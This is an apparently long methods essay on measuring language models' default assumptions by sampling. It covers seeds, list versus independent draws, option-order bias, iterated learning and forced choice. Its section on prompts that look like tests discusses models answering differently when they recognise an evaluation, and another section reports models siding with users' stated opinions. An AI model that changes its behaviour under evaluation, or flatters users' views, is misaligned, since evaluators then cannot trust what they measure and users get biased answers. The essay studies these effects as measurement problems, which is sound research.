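The randomness in sampling comes from outside the model. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes the sampler as a function of the token probabilities and a random number r between 0 and 1, so the same inputs always give the same token. On the 70/30 prompt, for example, the sampler might pick the American option whenever r is below 0.7. A seed determines the whole series of random numbers. Each request should use a different seed, because fifty requests with the same seed can return fifty copies of one answer, which amount to a single draw.

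A provider's cache can have the same effect by returning a stored answer when it receives an identical prompt. To reduce this risk, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, spread their requests over different sessions and API keys (the credentials that identify a customer).

Hidden instructions cause a different problem, because they change p(x) itself. They can come with open models too. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) compared successive training stages of an open model and found that answers were more concentrated after the stage that trains on preferences between answers. But the model from that stage also had a different default system prompt, so the study could not attribute the difference to the training.

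Providers also update models without changing the name that customers use. Suppose p(x) is 0.9 before an update and 0.1 after it, and an analyst takes 50 draws from each version. The pooled estimate would be about 0.5, which describes neither version. If the analyst sent all the English prompts before the update and all the Chinese ones after it, the update would look like an effect of language. Dated model versions help where a provider offers them. If a provider doesn't, analysts can get some protection by sending the prompts in random order and repeating a few of them at the start and end of the study.

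### Separate conversations or one long list

Asking for twenty answers in one message is cheaper than opening twenty conversations, but it measures something different. In separate conversations, every draw has the same probability of taking A for granted, Pr(A | x). In a list, the probability for item j is

Pr(A | x′, y₁, …, y_{j−1}),

where x′ is the prompt that asks for a list and the y's are the items already written. Each item depends on the ones before it, and even the first item answers a different prompt.

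Renda and colleagues asked LLaMA models and a related fine-tuned model for random numbers between 0 and 1 and for sentences from a tiny grammar. Separate draws usually came closer to the target distribution than lists did. In one list of ten sentences, most of those after the fifth contained "and", a word that was not in the grammar.

Newer models show the opposite ranking. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the target distributions when it wrote the values as a list. With a separate request for each value, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. However, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports lists that repeated every ten values, and lists of normally distributed numbers that always began within a very small range.

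Independent draws suit a study of assumptions better than lists do, even though lists did better in the newer experiments. Those experiments gave the model a target distribution and scored how closely its answers matched. A list helps with that task because the model can balance new items against earlier ones. A study of assumptions has no target distribution and aims to measure the model's own habits, including any skew. A model that describes American rules in nine out of ten separate conversations might cover ten countries when asked for ten answers at once. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that requesting several answers in one pass gives more variety than independent draws at similar quality. The added variety is useful for brainstorming, but it is a reason to avoid the method here.

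Putting several different questions into one request carries the same risk. *JevBench* (2026), a set of consistency tests for models that return probabilities for decisions, tested one system that reads all the questions in a request as one sequence. Reversing the order of the questions changed most of its answers. When the same question appeared twice in a request, the two answers often differed because the second copy came after the first. Nineteen other models passed all of these tests because they processed each question independently.

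### Why agreement between draws proves little

If 31 of 32 fresh conversations describe American law, p(x) is high for that prompt at those settings. Models often give the same answer repeatedly even when several are equally acceptable and nothing in the prompt favours any of them, so a high p(x) is not enough to show that the model has a strong assumption about where its users live.

Hou and Tang collected repeated answers to puzzles whose solutions they could count. In the symbolic version, five entities each take a different one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves exactly two, four or six valid assignments. They told the model in the prompt that any valid solution was acceptable. They ran 72 of these puzzles and 48 logic puzzles in ordinary language, and analysed 32 requests per puzzle to each of four open models. A model's default for a puzzle is the valid solution it gave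 most often.

| Puzzle type | Valid solutions | Default's share of valid answers | Expected top share if choosing uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 2 | 78–88% | 57% |
| Symbolic | 6 | 58–72% | 26% |
| Ordinary language | 4 | 65–78% | 35% |

The 57% may look odd, since a uniform choice between two solutions gives each one half the time. The figure exceeds 50% because the analyst picks out the winner after seeing the answers. With two draws, a fair choice gives a 2–0 split half the time and a 1–1 split the other half, so the leading solution's average share is 75%. With 32 draws, it is

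1/2 + C(32,16)/2³³ ≈ 0.570,

where C(32,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 draws out of 32. An exact 16–16 split happens only 14% of the time. Anyone who reports the most common answer needs a chance baseline calculated in this way.

Different models also tended to have the same default answer. Pairs of the three main models agreed on 63–81% of the symbolic puzzles and 66–77% of the language puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen uniformly, they would have agreed on about 30% and 39%, respectively. Finding the same answer in several models is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same cause may lead each of them to it.

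The models could still give other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one valid solution, the models produced it in 95–100% of cases on the symbolic puzzles, averaged over problems, even when it was a solution they rarely gave without those facts. So a rate near 100% for American law would show only that the model doesn't answer for Canada unasked, not that it can't.

#### Where the default comes from

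Much of the concentration came from how the puzzle was laid out. The models behaved as if they filled in the entity with the fewest remaining options first, tried values in the order the prompt listed them, and gave the first complete solution. Hou and Tang tested this rule on new puzzles, recording its predictions before generating any answers. They compared it with a rule that fills in the entities in name order. Where the two rules predicted different solutions, 42–48% of the three main models' answers matched the fewest-options rule and 11–16% matched name order. The models may not use the fewest-options rule to compute their answers.

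Reversing the order of the values also changed the default. When the labels were arbitrary words, the reversal raised the share of answers that gave the newly predicted solution by 42 to 49 percentage points. An analyst who drew 32 answers from one layout might have concluded that the model favoured a particular assignment, when another layout would have changed which one it gave most often.

Randomising the layout for each request made the answers more varied. On the six-solution puzzles, it raised the effective number of solutions given by Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, from 2.5 to 4.6. Across all the symbolic puzzles, it raised the effective share of solutions in use by 28–39 points. Telling the model to choose at random changed that share by between −2 and +2 points. Raising the temperature by 0.25 added 2 to 9 points, and a larger increase left two of the models with almost no valid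 answers. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to test whether agreement comes from the layout.

These puzzles have few solutions and state every relevant fact, unlike a legal question that leaves out the country. Each study has to measure for itself how much of the agreement on such a question comes from the question's presentation.

#### Ten identical programs from an incomplete request

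Programming tasks come closer to the legal case, because the request can leave out a detail that the program has to settle. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, without defining "maximum". Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that assumed this meant the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests expected the largest whole number.

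Richter and Papadakis studied 378 short Python tasks in versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. They drew ten programs per task from each of three models at temperature 0.8 and ran them on the same test inputs. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3–73.0% of the tasks. On 23–55% of tasks, the programs also shared a wrong interpretation. Many researchers treat disagreement between programs as a sign that a request is unclear, but the programs often agreed on these flawed descriptions.

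The 50.3–73.0% range probably overstates the agreement somewhat, since programs that differ only on untested inputs count as identical. Ten draws can also miss a less common interpretation. With 25 draws, the range fell to 23.8–61.6%. Eight of the nine combinations of model and flaw dropped by 3 to 8 percentage points, but Qwen3-32B on the ambiguous descriptions dropped from 73.0% to 23.8%.

A short calculation shows how much ten matching draws can rule out. If the other answers have a combined probability of ε, then k independent draws miss all of them with probability (1 − ε)^k. To keep that at or below δ, the number of draws must be at least

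k = log δ / log(1 − ε).

With δ = 0.05, ten matching draws rule out only alternatives with a combined probability above 26%, and 25 rule out those above 11%. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes 299 matching draws. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of one run of the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at over $391.

Lower temperatures make this kind of agreement more common, but it still occurs at temperature 1. On the original task descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini settled on one wrong interpretation in 15.1% of tasks at temperature 0.2 and 10.3% at temperature 1.

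### What a model states and what it samples

It would be quicker to ask the model how often it assumes American law, but evidence on random sampling suggests that its answer may not match its samples. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a probability distribution to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and asked for one outcome. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Yet for five of six types of distribution, it correctly identified the type and parameters for 90–100% of the target distributions.

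Changing the sampling settings did little to close the gap. Even when the researchers used the right answer to pick the best temperature for each distribution, the error fell by only 19%, because temperature can only sharpen or flatten the probabilities a model already has. Asking the model to write out several outcomes with their probabilities didn't solve the problem either. The larger models they tested without extra training were no better than the small one.

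These experiments show that a model can describe one distribution accurately while its answers follow another, which is reason enough to measure a model's habits by sampling. They don't directly test whether a model can predict its own habits, because the prompt specified the distribution.

The percentage of sampled answers that describe American law can differ from the probability the model assigns to the user being American. A model that put that probability at 70% might describe American law every time, since American is the best single guess. Estimating the probability from the answers requires a different procedure and stronger assumptions about how the model reaches them.

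### Iterated learning

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the last, and psychologists later adapted it to study people's background expectations. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 to recover the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before seeing any data.

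Their simplest example concerns how long men live. The prompt gives a man's current age, say 20, and the model predicts what age he might reach, say 65. Software then picks a random age between 1 and 65, such as 51, and puts it in the same prompt. If the model now predicts 78, the software picks the next age from between 1 and 78, and the process repeats. Only the new age carries over from one step to the next. After enough steps, the predictions should depend only on the model's assumptions about men in general, not on the starting age.

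#### Why the chain settles on the prior

Write h for the hypothesis (the lifespan) and d for the data (the current age). Each step draws data from p(d | h) and then a new hypothesis h′ from the posterior p(h′ | d), which a Bayesian reasoner obtains by multiplying the prior by the probability of the data. Suppose the hypotheses already follow the prior p(h). After one more step, the probability of h′ is

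Σ_d p(h′ | d) Σ_h p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′).

The procedure is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one, and this type is called Gibbs sampling. Each step leaves the prior unchanged. If the chain can also get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, its distribution will approach the prior from any starting point.

In an invented example, the prior probability that a user is American is 0.7. American users include a certain clue in their messages 80% of the time, and other users 20% of the time. A Bayesian gives "American" a probability of 0.90 after seeing a message with the clue and 0.37 after seeing one without it. If every chain starts from "not American", the share of chains at "American" after each of the first four steps is 48%, 63%, 68% and 69%, approaching the prior of 70%.

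#### The experiments with GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at temperature 1. They used only the last step of each chain, so 1,200 requests yielded about 100 draws from the supposed prior. In the 2025 conference version, they identify the model as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09.

One set of tasks covered everyday quantities, such as film running times, cake baking times and the length of poems. Judging by published graphs, GPT-4's most common predictions matched those from earlier experiments with people. The distributions differed for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, and GPT-4's was more accurate because people tend to overestimate those reigns. The conference version adds that GPT-4's priors often varied less than people's.

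In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how many heads would come up in another 100. The software used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. Over 12 steps, the estimated proportions of heads moved towards 0 and 1, as they had in human studies.

In the test most relevant to assumptions about cause and effect, GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. Zhu and Griffiths then used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to further questions with different sample sizes. They compared these predictions with those from two standard priors: a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, and a "sparse and strong" prior, which favours a few strong causes. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual answers, with the typical error in parentheses.

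| Effect of the protein | Recovered prior | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the gene on | 0.86 (0.19) | 0.85 (0.21) | 0.79 (0.25) |
| Turns the gene off | 0.79 (0.27) | 0.72 (0.26) | 0.68 (0.29) |

The recovered prior has the highest correlation in both rows, but its lead over the uniform prior is small, and in the second row its typical error is slightly larger than the uniform prior's. Zhu and Griffiths take the results as a sign that they recovered GPT-4's prior. A more cautious reading is that the recovered prior contains some information about GPT-4's later answers, but the uniform prior, which contains none, predicts them nearly as well.

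They also applied the method to events that GPT-4 usually declined to date when asked directly. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. Human experiments have not measured priors for these events, so the answers are hard to check.

#### Conditions that may fail

The proof requires the model to sample from the posterior. In the invented example, a model that always returned the more probable hypothesis would output "American" when given the clue and "not American" otherwise. The chain would then settle at 50% instead of 70%, with no visible sign of the error.

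The coin task is open to the same objection. If a model repeats the observed proportion, answering 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10, its estimates would also drift towards 0 and 1. Once ten flips come up all tails, it estimates zero heads, and every later set of flips is all tails too. After 12 steps, more than half of such chains would be at exactly 0 or 1. The U-shaped result could therefore come from a prior that favours extreme coins or from copying the data. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this task and proposes a way to tell whether a model samples or decides deterministically.

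The model must also update consistently. If a Bayesian reasoner generates data from its own predictions and learns from them, its predictions may change but should not drift in any direction on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that this property, called the martingale property, held for short sequences but failed for longer ones in some settings. The prompts in iterated learning contain little data, so the failure may not apply to them, but it undercuts any general claim that models reason as Bayesians. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), earlier work found the broad dynamics of iterated learning in non-Bayesian learners as well. So a chain may well drift towards a model's biases even if its final percentages are not prior probabilities.

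The way the experimenter generates data is another source of error. The lifespan task picks ages uniformly up to the predicted lifespan. If the model answers as though the man in the question were a typical patient or pensioner, it assumes a different distribution of ages, and the chain may not settle on the model's prior.

A chain can also stop too early. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the film-earnings chains settled only at step 11 of 12. They estimated that the coin chains settled in a single step, although they also describe a gradual move towards the extremes. For causal strengths they used the Mann–Whitney test, which is good at detecting upward or downward shifts. If they also used it for the coins, it could easily have missed estimates spreading evenly in both directions.

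In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used a stricter check when studying the colours GPT-4 associates with objects such as strawberries. They ran four chains of 500 steps from different starting points and compared variation within chains with variation between them. The chains in which GPT-4 filled in one missing number of a colour code typically settled within ten steps. The chains in which it chose between two colours took longest. The proof for that method requires the model to choose each colour with a probability proportional to how well it fits. If the model always chose the better colour, the chain would move towards the best one and mostly stay there.

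The four methods they compared gave different results for GPT-4. On a scale from 0 (identical to human answers) to 1 (no overlap), the distance for lavender was 0.81 with the two-colour method and 1.00 when they simply asked for a colour. For strawberries, simply asking came closest to human answers, at 0.80, while the other three methods each scored 0.93. Part of the distance is probably noise, since each comparison spread 500 samples over 1,800 colour categories. But if all four methods had recovered the same distribution, the results should have been closer together.

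Finally, a chain depends on its prompt. Zhu and Griffiths reran the causal task with four other cover stories and again found priors resembling those of people, which is encouraging for that task. But each cover story yields its own prior, so a claim about a population of prompts would require chains on many of them. A chain about users' countries would also have to ask the model at every step where the user lives, and a model could infer the country well when asked but still describe American law by default.

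## How wording and answer format create false patterns

Suppose an analyst asks a model sixty legal questions that don't specify which country's law applies, samples ten answers to each, and finds that most use American law. The model could be assuming American law by default, but the way the analyst asked could also explain the result. If every question came with a list of countries with the United States at the top, a tendency to pick the first item would produce the same answers. The analyst would then be wrong to conclude that the model assumes American law, even though the sampling error was small.

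### Why more paraphrases may not help

The earlier formula for the rate on wording j of question i was θ + a_i + b_ij, where the wording effects b_ij average out to zero. A feature that all the wordings share adds a constant, c:

p_ij = θ + c + a_i + b_ij.

Averaging over J wordings of one question shrinks the variance of the wording effects from σ_b² to σ_b²/J, but it doesn't change c. The squared error to expect from these two sources is

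c² + σ_b²/J.

If c is 0.15 and σ_b is 0.10, the typical error is 0.18 with one wording and 0.15 with a hundred. The hundred wordings would give a standard error of 0.01, so the analyst would be very confident in a figure that is 15 points too high.

People and models usually paraphrase a prompt by changing the words and keeping everything else, including the options, their order and any opinion the user states. To remove c, the analyst has to vary the feature that causes it. If one version of a prompt raises the rate by c and its mirror image lowers it by c, the average of the two rates is free of the bias, and half their difference estimates c. Only some of the artefacts below have a natural mirror image.

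### Option order and labels

A model answers a multiple-choice question by outputting a label such as "A". Training may have made some labels or positions more probable than others, regardless of the options' content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) measured this by asking 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The paper used each model's label probabilities as its answer.

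One question asks whether "this person" has given birth in the past 12 months. In the paper's illustration, a model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 when A means yes, and gives A 0.80 and B 0.15 when A means no. When each pair is rescaled to add up to one, the probability of "yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, for an average of 52%.

The paper defines A-bias as the average probability of the label A over all orderings, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. In the illustration it is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. All the models had substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer had the most. The models favoured the label A even when it was no longer first, whereas people tend to favour the first option in a survey.

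#### What randomising the options did

With the options in their original order, the spread of a model's answers depended heavily on the model's size and hardly at all on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged over the possible orderings, up to 5,000 per question (50 for OpenAI's models). The base models' answers became almost uniform on every question (close to 50/50 when there were two options), so their apparent opinions had come mostly from the order and labels of the options.

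Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but on average they were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 resembled the census most, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This gives a simple explanation for some earlier findings. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of American social groups and found that base models aligned most with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the closest to uniform, so someone answering at random would resemble them too. The relationship also held in two other collections, of about 1,500 and 2,300 survey questions.

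#### What averaging can hide

A model can have a preference even if its answers average close to 50% across both answer orders. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are s + b when "yes" comes first and s − b when it comes second, where s is the effect of the content and b is the effect of the position. With s = 1 and b = 3, the model answers "yes" 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, an average of 55%. Without the position effect, it would answer "yes" 73% of the time. In the extreme case, a model that always picks A averages exactly 50%, whatever else it has learned.

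Randomising the order of the options therefore stops it from creating a false opinion, but can hide a real one. If the two effects add up in this way, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers s. In the birth example, s is 0.17 and b is 1.84, so position matters about eleven times as much as content.

The census is also a questionable standard because the prompt doesn't identify "this person" or their country. A model that reproduced American percentages would be assuming the person is American. Uniform answers show that the model doesn't resemble the American population, but not that it answered badly.

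#### Newer models and other ways of reading the answer

Newer base models still have this problem. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three of them opinion questions on which two American groups gave different majority answers. The models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Whether such a model looks Democratic or Republican therefore depends on which party's answer comes first. Liu and colleagues excluded these outputs from their analysis because the base models had not yet learned to answer in the required format.

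An answer's position and its label can each create false patterns, so they need separate tests. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested for position by reversing the pairing of labels and answers, and for label by replacing letters with other labels, such as the digits 0 to 3. They measured each model's answers by the probability of the label, the probability of the full answer, and sampled text. All three measures varied a lot with the form of the prompt, so sampling text doesn't avoid the problem.

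### Tests of cultural alignment

A model's cultural alignment is how closely its answers match the views common in a culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this alignment stays the same when the format changes, using five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Khan and colleagues first used 180 questions with four-point answer scales. They varied the direction of the scale and whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of an option. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between countries in human answers, which was 0.114. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a model could appear to hold a different country's views because the scale ran the other way. They did not vary the format for people, so their results don't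 show whether people's answers would shift less.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues looked for values in the models' decisions. They used GPT-4o to rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, making 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. They then tested which letters the models preferred, varying whether the model compared the two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, which role the model played, and whether it gave reasons before its rating. The table shows their effect sizes, with an asterisk where p is below 0.01.

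| Cultural dimension | Comparing or rating alone | Length of scale | Role | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
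| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Asking for reasons had the largest effects, but their reported sizes can be misleading. For the first and last columns, the paper defines the effect as |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|, where each μ is a condition's mean rating and each w is its share of the answers. This equals half the difference between the means when both conditions have the same number of answers, but if the numbers differ, it can be well above zero even when the means are identical. The asterisks are a safer guide because they are based on reshuffling the ratings between conditions while keeping the group sizes fixed.

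Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They had the models answer on behalf of 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. In both the model and human data, groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. Each model answered for only 13 of the countries, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between models. The human data don't have this problem, and they are a reason not to infer a general cultural outlook from questions on one subject.

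Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country didn't work well either. The distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' human answers, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. Part of this gap may arise because national averages are closer together than individual answers.

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Khan and colleagues cite this study as showing that small changes in phrasing can matter more than the differences between preferences. They found similar instability in later models, and in decisions as well as questionnaires. But the later IssueBench experiments, which used realistic writing requests as prompts, found majority stances on most issues. An unstable questionnaire score therefore doesn't show that a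 model has no consistent tendencies in ordinary use.

### Forced choice

A forced choice makes the model pick a side even when it barely favours one. Let u_a and u_b measure how strongly the model favours options a and b. With only those two options and a temperature of zero, the model picks a whenever u_a is larger, however small the gap. If a neutral option is available, the model might choose a or b only when the gap exceeds some threshold τ. A gap smaller than τ would then look like a firm ranking or like neutrality, depending on whether the neutral option is offered.

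Khan and colleagues applied this to a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs at temperature 1. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but answered "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o values lives equally when it has the choice. The data fit that reading, but also a small preference below the threshold or a trained reluctance to rank lives in public. Their experiment shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not whether any stable preference underlies it. Format also affected free-text responses in the jurisdiction audit, where American rules became far more common in English answers when the models had to give a single answer.

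A better design offers the neutral option in half the prompts and reports how often the model takes it and how the remaining answers split. The analyst also has to decide how to count responses in which the model picks none of the options. Shen and colleagues divided each such response equally among the options. If the model picks the first of four options 60% of the time and none of them 40% of the time, this method credits the first option with 70% and the others with 10% each, although the model never chose them. Reporting the 40% separately avoids crediting options with choices the model didn't make.

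### The user's stated view

Users often reveal an opinion before asking a question, and a model may agree with it. An analyst who includes such opinions in the prompts could mistake this agreement for the model's own view. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that separates the two.

In one prompt, the user believes abortion is totally justified and asks whether it is. In another, a user with the same belief asks whether abortion is totally unjustified. Two more prompts repeat both questions for a user with the opposite belief. A model with a fixed view sides with the user in half of these cases, and so does a model that always says yes. A rate above 50% therefore suggests that the user's opinion is influencing the model's answers.

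Adas and colleagues wrote prompts of this kind on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and sent each prompt to each model ten times. Other prompts explicitly told the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the user's view. The table gives the percentages for each model.

| Model | Sided with the user's stated view | Followed an instruction to support or challenge it |
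|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.3 | 80.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 51.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.5 | 75.0 |

If the answer follows the user with probability f and otherwise follows a fixed view, the rate is f + (1 − f)/2, or (1 + f)/2. Qwen's 56.5% would then mean that it followed the user in about 13% of answers. Stated opinions had a small effect on these models, with rates from 43% to 57% depending on the topic. Explicit instructions had a large effect, with rates from 63% to 84%.

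The first column slightly understates the effect for Gemini because it counts the 7.6% of cases where Gemini declined to say yes or no as not siding with the user. Among the answers that did take a side, 54% took the user's. The yes-or-no format may also have hidden some agreement, because a model can side with the user in tone and emphasis without changing its verdict. A high score in the second column isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who asks for one side of an argument may want only that side.

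### What the question takes for granted

A question can also imply an assumption, as when asking for evidence against a claim implies that some exists. When Adas and colleagues told models to challenge the statement that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, some answers rejected it by citing spherical or hyperbolic geometry. The statement is true in flat geometry, which people normally assume, but the instruction had pushed the models to drop that assumption. Inferring the models' default assumptions about geometry from these answers would therefore give the wrong result.

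Asking for an extra detail can change the rest of the answer. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025), one task was to name ten famous Olympic swimmers and their countries. When the researchers stopped asking for the countries, the lists leaned even more heavily towards North America, presumably because asking for them had made nationality seem relevant.

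The opposite happened with recipes. The original prompt asked for each recipe's dietary restrictions, and removing that request produced recipes that covered more restrictions. Intuition about which way a prompt will shift the answers is therefore unreliable, and the way to check a suspect phrase is to run the question with and without it.

### Tone and persona

In their cover-letter experiment, Khan and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Changing the role had some of the largest effects in the experiment. Preferences changed significantly on three of the six dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation. They call these variations trivial, but that is debatable because an applicant and an employer may reasonably want different things from a letter.

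Smaller changes of tone may matter less. Adas and colleagues compared users who "believe" something with users who "think" it. The verb had no systematic effect when the prompt gave an instruction. Without an instruction, "believe" reduced agreement on the biology and physics facts, but overall rates were similar.

Naming a country in a prompt can change a model's answers less than that country's customs would suggest. Arunasalam and colleagues asked models to work out a restaurant bill including a tip. Specifying the United States raised the tips slightly, but they stayed well below the customary 20%. Specifying Japan lowered them only slightly, although people there consider tipping rude. An analyst who used the Japanese prompt to check whether the models had been assuming an American restaurant would see little change. That could mean the models hadn't assumed one, or that the added context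 was too weak to override their tendency to tip.

### Socially desirable answers

People tend to give survey answers that they expect others to approve of. Factorial surveys reduce this by describing an invented person with several attributes and asking for a judgement, such as whether a landlord would invite them to view a flat. Because the attributes vary independently, a regression can estimate the effect of each one:

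rating = β₀ + Σ β_k · attribute_k + error,

where β_k is the change in the rating when attribute k changes and the others stay the same.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to eleven models and to roughly 500 people per survey. They drew 200 answers to each description with the rating scale in its original order and 200 with its labels reversed. This cancels a tendency to favour particular numbers.

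In the landlord survey, people rated trans women 0.21 points and trans men 0.20 points lower than cisgender men on a five-point scale. The base version of Llama 70B gave similar results, with differences of −0.18 and −0.21. The instruction-tuned version rated both groups 0.05 points higher than cisgender men. Several other instruction-tuned models also favoured trans women, and in the hiring survey the Llama and Mistral models favoured African American applicants over white applicants.

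Two other tests complicate the conclusion, suggested by these results alone, that instruction tuning removed or reversed the bias. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that the given text doesn't answer and scores how far wrong guesses follow stereotypes, with zero meaning no lean towards or against them. The instruction-tuned Llama 70B scored 6.1 overall and 32.1 on age. BOLD has models continue sentences from Wikipedia. The continuations were more toxic for African Americans than for European Americans, although they also scored as more positive in sentiment for African Americans.

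Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger approving responses that models learned in post-training. This would explain why a method that reduces socially desirable answers in people doesn't reduce them in models. Reversing the scale can't remove such an effect, because the effect depends on the attribute itself and is therefore part of β_k.

They did not test the explanation directly, and their summary overstates some of their evidence. BBQ also names social groups, so it differs from the surveys in more than explicitness. Llama 70B's scores for gender identity and race were only 1.4 and 1.6, close to no bias. They also say base models scored higher on BBQ than instruction-tuned ones, but in their table this is true only of the Qwen models. Mistral's score rose from 2.2 to 11.9 with instruction tuning, and Llama 8B's rose from 2.3 to 8.6.

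A cleaner test would keep the scenario fixed and vary whether the text names the group or implies it. In a similar 2024 experiment, cited by Weeber and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues found little prejudice when the text named a person's race but substantial prejudice when African American English signalled it. The same approach would suit other assumptions, such as where a user lives.

### Prompts that look like tests

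Lists of lettered options and invented people who differ in one attribute are rare in ordinary chats and common in published evaluations. A model could pick up on such features and answer differently. Let r(x) be the probability that the model treats prompt x as a test, p₁(x) the rate of assumption A when it does, and p₀(x) the rate when it does not. The study then estimates

E[p₀(x)] + E[r(x) · (p₁(x) − p₀(x))].

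The second term is the bias. Suppose a model assumes American law in 50% of ordinary answers but only 20% of answers to prompts that look like tests, because it compares countries more carefully there. If it treats 60% of the study's prompts as tests, the study will report 32% instead of 50%. Drawing more samples won't correct this, and neither will paraphrasing the prompts if the new versions look just as artificial.

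Human participants can guess the purpose of a study too. Arunasalam and colleagues note that their participants, who did 30 tasks in a row, may have realised that the tasks concerned values and chosen what seemed most ethical. The models did each task in a fresh conversation, so they could not infer this from the series. A single prompt can still reveal the purpose, for example when one shop sells customers' data, the other doesn't, and the only other difference is the price. All six models always chose the shop that protected privacy, compared with 70% of people. That may be a real default, a response to an obvious test, or both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

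Comparing artificial prompts with real requests shows whether the results carry over, but it can't show whether a difference comes from the model recognizing a test, because the prompts also differ in length, topic and style. An analyst can isolate that effect by keeping the request the same and adding or removing the features that suggest a test. Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested is less informative, because the question itself suggests a test. Until someone has made one of these comparisons for a given model and topic, a rate measured on artificial prompts doesn't show how the model responds to real requests.

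### Patterns that survive a change of wording

Some results change little when the prompt is reworded. Arunasalam and colleagues gave 30 everyday tasks to six models from 2023 and 2024, with 100 fresh conversations per task, and to 100 people in the United States. They later repeated two of the tasks with three new paraphrases each. Most outcomes did not change, though GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models varied occasionally.

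By contrast, putting the options in three new orders substantially changed the choices of all six models, but none of the orders made those choices resemble the human participants' choices. An analyst could therefore report that the models differed from people in every order tested, but could not say which option a model prefers without specifying the order.

The models also differed from people on the 19 of 30 tasks that had no ordered options. One task asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next. English was chosen by 56% of people but by none of the models, which mostly suggested Portuguese or French. Option order can't explain that result. The models may have assumed that the person already knew English, perhaps because the prompt was in English. Asking the same question in Spanish would help test whether the prompt's language mattered.

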